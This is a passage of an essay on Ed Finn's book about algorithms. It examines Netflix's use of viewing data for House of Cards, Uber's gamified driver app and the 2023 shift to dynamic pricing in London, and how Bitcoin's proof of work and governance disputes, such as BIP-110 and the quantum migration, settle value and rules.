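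That reply seems right, but it doesn't establish an aesthetic of abstraction. The makers had insisted on a full season before Netflix made its offer, so the data can explain the second season at most, and Sarandos's need to win them over might also explain that. Willimon denies that releasing all the episodes at once changed how he wrote. He also admired *The Sopranos* and *The Wire*, which had told long, patient stories on cable television without Netflix's involvement. A slow plot also isn't an abstraction in the sense Finn uses elsewhere in the book, a simplified model of something.

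### Later decisions, and what would settle the matter

Netflix's data showed that programs about children, programs with 1980s nostalgia and programs with Winona Ryder all did badly. *Stranger Things* had all three features, but Netflix made it anyway, and it became the company's biggest success at the time, according to a book by Chris Bingham and Rory McDonald quoted in UNC Executive Development's *When Pursuing Innovation, Ignore the Data and “Trust Your Gut”*. The example shows that executives could overrule the data, but not that doing so was wise, because management books are less likely to cover series that failed as the data predicted.

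Netflix's statements suggest that data plays a limited role in commissioning. In 2020 it said that executives made the key decisions and used data to find similar titles and estimate audience size. Van Es studied the company's public statements from 2012 to early 2022, which are good evidence of how it wanted to appear but weaker evidence of what happened in its meetings. She also objects to treating data and human judgment as opposed, because people design the systems and interpret their output. The column *Industry Lore and Algorithmic Programming on Netflix* (2015) makes a similar point about the staff who interpret the data.

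Data may matter more once a series exists, because Netflix then knows how many people watched it and how many finished. After Netflix canceled the animated comedy *Tuca & Bertie* in 2019, its creator, Lisa Hanawalt, complained that critical praise made no difference to an algorithm. However, Adalian watched executives with memos in front of them discuss whether to renew two other series, so people were making these decisions in 2018. A cancellation based on viewing figures affects a story more drastically than any note to the writers could, whoever makes the decision.

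The writers' and Netflix's records would settle whether data shaped *House of Cards*. Willimon wrote several drafts of the first episode before Netflix was involved, so Netflix can't have influenced anything in them. Comparing those drafts with the finished season would show what changed, and the writers' emails and Netflix's comments on the scripts might show why. If a scene changed soon after somebody passed on a viewing figure, Gimse's version of the claim would gain its first direct support. To support the weaker claim, that data gave the writers more time, the memo in which Sarandos's staff estimated the audience would need to show that Netflix would have ordered only one season without that estimate.

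## Uber and Bitcoin: work and trust handed to software

Uber and Bitcoin both let strangers do business without the intermediary who would once have vouched for them. Uber's software does much of the work of a taxi firm's dispatcher and manager, and Bitcoin's software replaces the bank that keeps the accounts. Finn's chapters on them examine how these arrangements affect work and money, respectively.

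### The taxi ride as a game

A passenger who opens Uber sees a simplified map with small pictures of cars and can watch one of them approach. The app takes payment automatically, and afterwards driver and passenger rate each other. The publisher's description of Finn's book, which Marshall reproduces in his *What Algorithms Want*, lists "cartoon maps and black box accounting" among its subjects. The map shows where the car is, but not how long the driver has been waiting for a job or how much of the fare the driver will get.

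Finn leads up to Uber with *Cow Clicker*, a game in which players could click on a picture of a cow once every six hours. Bogost designed it to show how empty such games were, but it attracted 50,000 people. Finn also discusses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which hands out small tasks to people the customer never meets, much like Netflix's hidden taggers. Kara reports that Finn considers game-like screens so important to companies such as Uber that he renames the "sharing economy" the "interface economy". Finn thinks Uber's secrecy about prices and the share drivers receive makes it even more like "an arbitrary video game".

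The driver's screen resembles a game more closely than the passenger's does. Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, describe the driver app that Uber released in 2018, a year after Finn's book. The app colored busy areas deep red and had a large blue button marked "LET'S GO". Completed "missions", such as a run of consecutive trips, appeared in green and unfinished ones in red. Some drivers played along, which Vasudevan and Chan call grinding, while others used the features in ways Uber hadn't intended. The researchers relied on Uber's publicity and drivers' online posts, so they can show that both kinds of play exist but not how common either is.

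Uber later added Trip Radar in some American cities. It shows one trip to several drivers at once and gives it to whoever accepts first. Sam Vance, a driver in Ohio, compared it to the children's game Hungry Hungry Hippos in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*. He once hurriedly accepted a five-hour round trip to Cleveland that paid $90.

### Adam Smith and the passenger

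Finn takes a more serious worry from Adam Smith, who argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we feel for other people by imagining ourselves in their place. Marshall explains that, on this view, markets depend on the same exercise, because buyers and sellers who can imagine each other's position have a reason to behave decently. Uber's app makes much of this unnecessary. A star rating replaces a judgment of character, and the company guarantees that the stranger can be trusted. Selisker, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes Finn's concern that "the imaginative work of empathy has been outsourced to the algorithm".

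Passengers had already given up much of this work before Uber. Someone who hails a cab relies on a license and a meter, and needn't think about the driver at all. But both people in a metered cab see the same fare, while an Uber passenger doesn't know what the driver will earn from the trip, and the driver may not know what the passenger paid. It is hard to imagine yourself in someone's place without knowing such a basic fact.

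Some British drivers got around this by asking passengers what they had paid. One told researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Others concluded that Uber was robbing both drivers and passengers. Smith's kind of sympathy returned once driver and passenger compared figures. Uber has since banned drivers from asking.

### Does any business reveal its margins?

Clegg is unimpressed by Finn's complaint about secrecy. In a piece also titled *What Algorithms Want*, Clegg asks what conventional business shares this sort of information with its customers. Shoppers don't know the markup at their corner store or what a McDonald's franchisee earns.

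This defense works well against complaints from Uber's passengers, who see a price and can refuse it, but not against complaints from its drivers. Uber's advertising presented both drivers and riders as its clients. If drivers are clients, Uber's cut is the price they pay for its service, and a corner store shows customers its prices. If they are workers, the cut helps determine their wages. A McDonald's franchisee may keep her profits private, but she knows what share of her sales she owes McDonald's.

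When Finn's book came out, British drivers knew their share of each fare too. Fares depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers' weekly statements no longer listed fares. Finn's complaint therefore fits the Uber of 2023 better than the Uber he wrote about, at least in Britain.

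On a hypothetical trip with a £20 fare and a fixed cut of 25 percent, Uber keeps £5 and the driver gets £15. If rain pushes the fare up to £28, the driver gets £21 and Uber £7, so both gain. If the software instead sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, the driver sees only the pay offered. The passenger might pay £20 and the driver accept £12, which leaves Uber with £8, or 40 percent. When it rains, the fare may rise to £28 and the offer only to £15, and then Uber keeps 46 percent. On another £20 trip, Uber might pay the driver £22 and lose £2.

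### What the drivers' records show

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied data from 258 Uber drivers on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange requested the data from Uber on the drivers' behalf under British data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the records a company holds about them. The drivers then gave the data to the researchers. It included passengers' fares, although a change in Uber's systems left a gap of about a year before dynamic pricing began.

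The table below gives two figures for hourly pay because Uber and the British courts disagree about when a driver is working. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that working time includes time spent waiting for a job with the app on. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping the passenger off. The figures compare the years before and after the change, and are adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs.

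| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's cut, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut, median | 25% | 29% |

Uber replied to press reports of very high cuts by saying that its take rate had been stable for years. The mean cut per trip supports this, but it can be lower than Uber's share of total fares. If Uber takes nothing from a £6 fare and half of a £40 fare, its mean cut is 25 percent, yet it keeps £20 of the £46, or 43 percent. Binns and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which Uber tended to take a larger percentage of higher fares and drivers tended to earn less per minute on those trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it made a loss.

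Hourly pay fell by 14 percent with waiting included but by only 3 percent without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. Drivers blamed the longer waits on recruitment, since a waiting driver costs Uber almost nothing. A fixed commission wouldn't have prevented them. The researchers say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because traffic, demand and the number of drivers were changing too. Their volunteers may also have had more grievances than most of Uber's 100,000 British drivers. Still, of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

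The same records allow a test of Finn's word "arbitrary". The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, including distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 trips did worse on 2023 trips than guessing the average every time. But a model trained on 2023 trips accounted for 89 percent of the variation in 2024. The new pay system therefore has a pattern and isn't arbitrary. Still, drivers had to discard much of what they had learned about which jobs were worth taking, and each driver has only their own trips to learn from.

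Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company wants to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on each driver's behavior. This complicates Finn's point about empathy, because the company is trying to understand the driver's position in order to set a price. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that such a system could learn the lowest rate a driver would accept. He added that he had no evidence of Uber doing this, and that the company's secrecy made it impossible to check.

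### What drivers get in return

When Uber made a similar change in American cities, its spokesman said drivers would gain "more control and choice" because they could now see the fare and destination before accepting a trip. Long trips would pay less and short ones more, but Uber had observed no effect on earnings in cities that had used the system for over six months. Vance showed reporters a trip for which the passenger paid $30, Vance got $14 and Uber got $13. Uber called his examples unrepresentative. In Britain, Uber has begun to show drivers its average cut for the week, but not its cut of each trip.

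Drivers also value choosing their own hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, the economists Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier, Peter Rossi and Emily Oehlsen (2019) used data on Uber drivers' hourly earnings to estimate the lowest pay drivers would accept at different times. They found that drivers gained more than twice as much above that minimum as they would have in less flexible jobs. Talk of games and exploitation can easily obscure this large benefit. But British drivers also chose their hours when Uber took a fixed 25 percent, so flexibility doesn't justify hiding the fare.

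People at Uber decided to separate fares from pay, although software now calculates every offer. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires human oversight of automated decisions about platform workers. Under the directive, only a person can suspend or close a worker's account.

### How Bitcoin does without a bank

Drivers who objected to Uber's rules could take the company to court. Bitcoin has no company behind it. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed it in 2008 and started it the following January, wanting electronic money that needed no central authority. A bank prevents customers from spending the same money twice by keeping the accounts itself. Bitcoin's users share a public ledger, the blockchain, and proof of work determines who adds the next page. A 2019 article in the London Review of Books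 explains the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The payer signs a message with a secret number, called a private key, and sends it across the network.
2. Computers belonging to "miners" check that the payer has the coins and hasn't already spent them. They gather about 2,000 payments into a page, or block.
3. Each miner adds an arbitrary number to the block and runs everything through a formula called a hash. The result is a string of 256 ones and zeros that nobody can predict.
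4. If the string starts with enough zeros, the miner wins. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
5. The winner sends out the block and receives some new coins. Other computers can check the result with very little work.

Each digit has an even chance of being zero, so ten zeros at the start would take 1,024 tries on average, and every further zero doubles the work. One winning string from September 2018 began with 75 zeros, which comes up about once in 38 billion trillion tries. Each block also includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo all the work since then faster than the other miners extended the real ledger.

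### What gives a bitcoin its value?

Finn approaches Bitcoin through high-speed share trading. Marshall quotes an example from Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* in which all of one second's trading in a stock took place within two thousandths of a second. Finn notes that people take about a hundred times as long to react. Traders profit at this speed by being well placed in a network, a kind of algorithmic arbitrage, and needn't know anything about the companies whose shares they trade. Finn sees Bitcoin as part of the same shift from valuing things to valuing networks of relations. *Counting Bitcoin*, his chapter on the currency, states in its abstract that Bitcoin defines its unit "through computational cycles" and so moves currency to "an algorithmic value system".

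Bitcoin's rate of production doesn't support the idea that computation gives the coins their value. The software is designed to produce one block every ten minutes, or about 144 a day. Each block now earns its miner 3.125 new coins, for a total of about 450 a day. If miners double their computing power, blocks come faster until the software adjusts the difficulty, which it does every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. Production then returns to about 450 coins a day, even though the miners are doing twice as much computation.

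Buyers set bitcoin's price. On 5 December 2026 a bitcoin cost $44,392, 11.46 percent less than a day earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026). A day's new coins were worth about $20 million, down from nearly $23 million, though they took about as much computing to produce. The price often affects how much computing miners do. After it fell in 2018, many miners could no longer pay their electricity bills, and the network's computing power halved between the end of August and the start of December.

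Computation matters indirectly, because few people would pay for a coin that others could easily forge. A bitcoin is a chain of recorded payments and, as Finn rightly says, not a thing. It has value only because other people accept it. But most pounds and dollars were already electronic records when Bitcoin began, so Bitcoin mainly changed who keeps the records.

Finn connects this change in value with the public sphere, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's name for the space where eighteenth-century citizens discussed matters of common concern. Finn fears an era in which "arbitrage trumps content", and the clearest example is journalism. He writes that writers at many blogs had come to write first for Facebook's algorithms and only then for readers. Bitcoin fits this worry less well, because its ledger is public and its developers argue over its rules on open mailing lists, often in terms outsiders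 can follow.

### Who changes the rules?

According to Kara, Bitcoin's users trust a computational system instead of states and banks, and treat its code as law. This works as long as they all run compatible code, which some of them stopped doing in August 2026.

The quarrel was over BIP-110, a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal that would have limited the pictures, text and other non-financial data in the ledger for a year. Supporters hoped to free up space and lower fees, while opponents called it censorship. The proposal needed the support of 55 percent of the network's computing power and had 2.53 percent, according to Monitor's *Napad na Bitcoin hitro propadel* (2026). On 8 August its supporters' software began rejecting blocks that didn't signal agreement, and the ledger split in two. The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) reported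 that evening that the supporters' version had gained only two blocks and was already seven behind.

Each version was valid under its own rules, so no calculation could show which one was Bitcoin. The developer Murch (2026) wanted the proposal closed as obsolete. Greg Tonoski, who ran the new software, objected that about 18,000 computers were enforcing it and that he was still accepting payments. Luke Dashjr goes further in *Draft BIP*, calling the majority's blocks invalid and its currency "Spamcoin". His side has since switched to a different guessing contest, one that existing mining machines can't be used for. In practice, the miners had settled the matter by staying with the old rules.

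A harder decision, still unresolved, is how to protect Bitcoin from quantum computers. A powerful enough one could break the mathematics behind Bitcoin's present signatures, letting a thief work out an owner's private key. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 34 percent of all bitcoin is exposed in this way. The draft would give owners about three years before the network stopped accepting payments to old-style addresses. Two years later, old signatures alone would no longer be enough to spend coins, and owners who hadn't moved theirs would need further proof that a quantum thief couldn't supply.

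Some owners have died or lost their keys, and nobody yet knows how to design such a proof for the oldest type of address. Lopp and colleagues argue that the plan would be "at most mildly confiscatory" if most coins prove recoverable. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin’s quantum migration plan forces the network to choose* describes the alternatives as freezing vulnerable coins or risking their theft. Proof of work can't determine which is worse, because that is a question about property and fairness.

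On 3 December 2026, nine Bitcoin developers made signatures designed to resist quantum computers their top priority, in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026). They knew of no concrete attack, but cited discoveries that the US government had mentioned the day before. They plan to publish drafts by the end of January 2027, and say adoption will depend on Bitcoin's users. Those users have very unequal influence. Miners can refuse to produce blocks under new rules, while someone who owns only a few coins can join the argument online or sell. Coinbase, a large exchange, has already published its requirements for the new signatures, which Ivezic (2026) analyzes in *Coinbase's Bitcoin Post-Quantum Requirements*.
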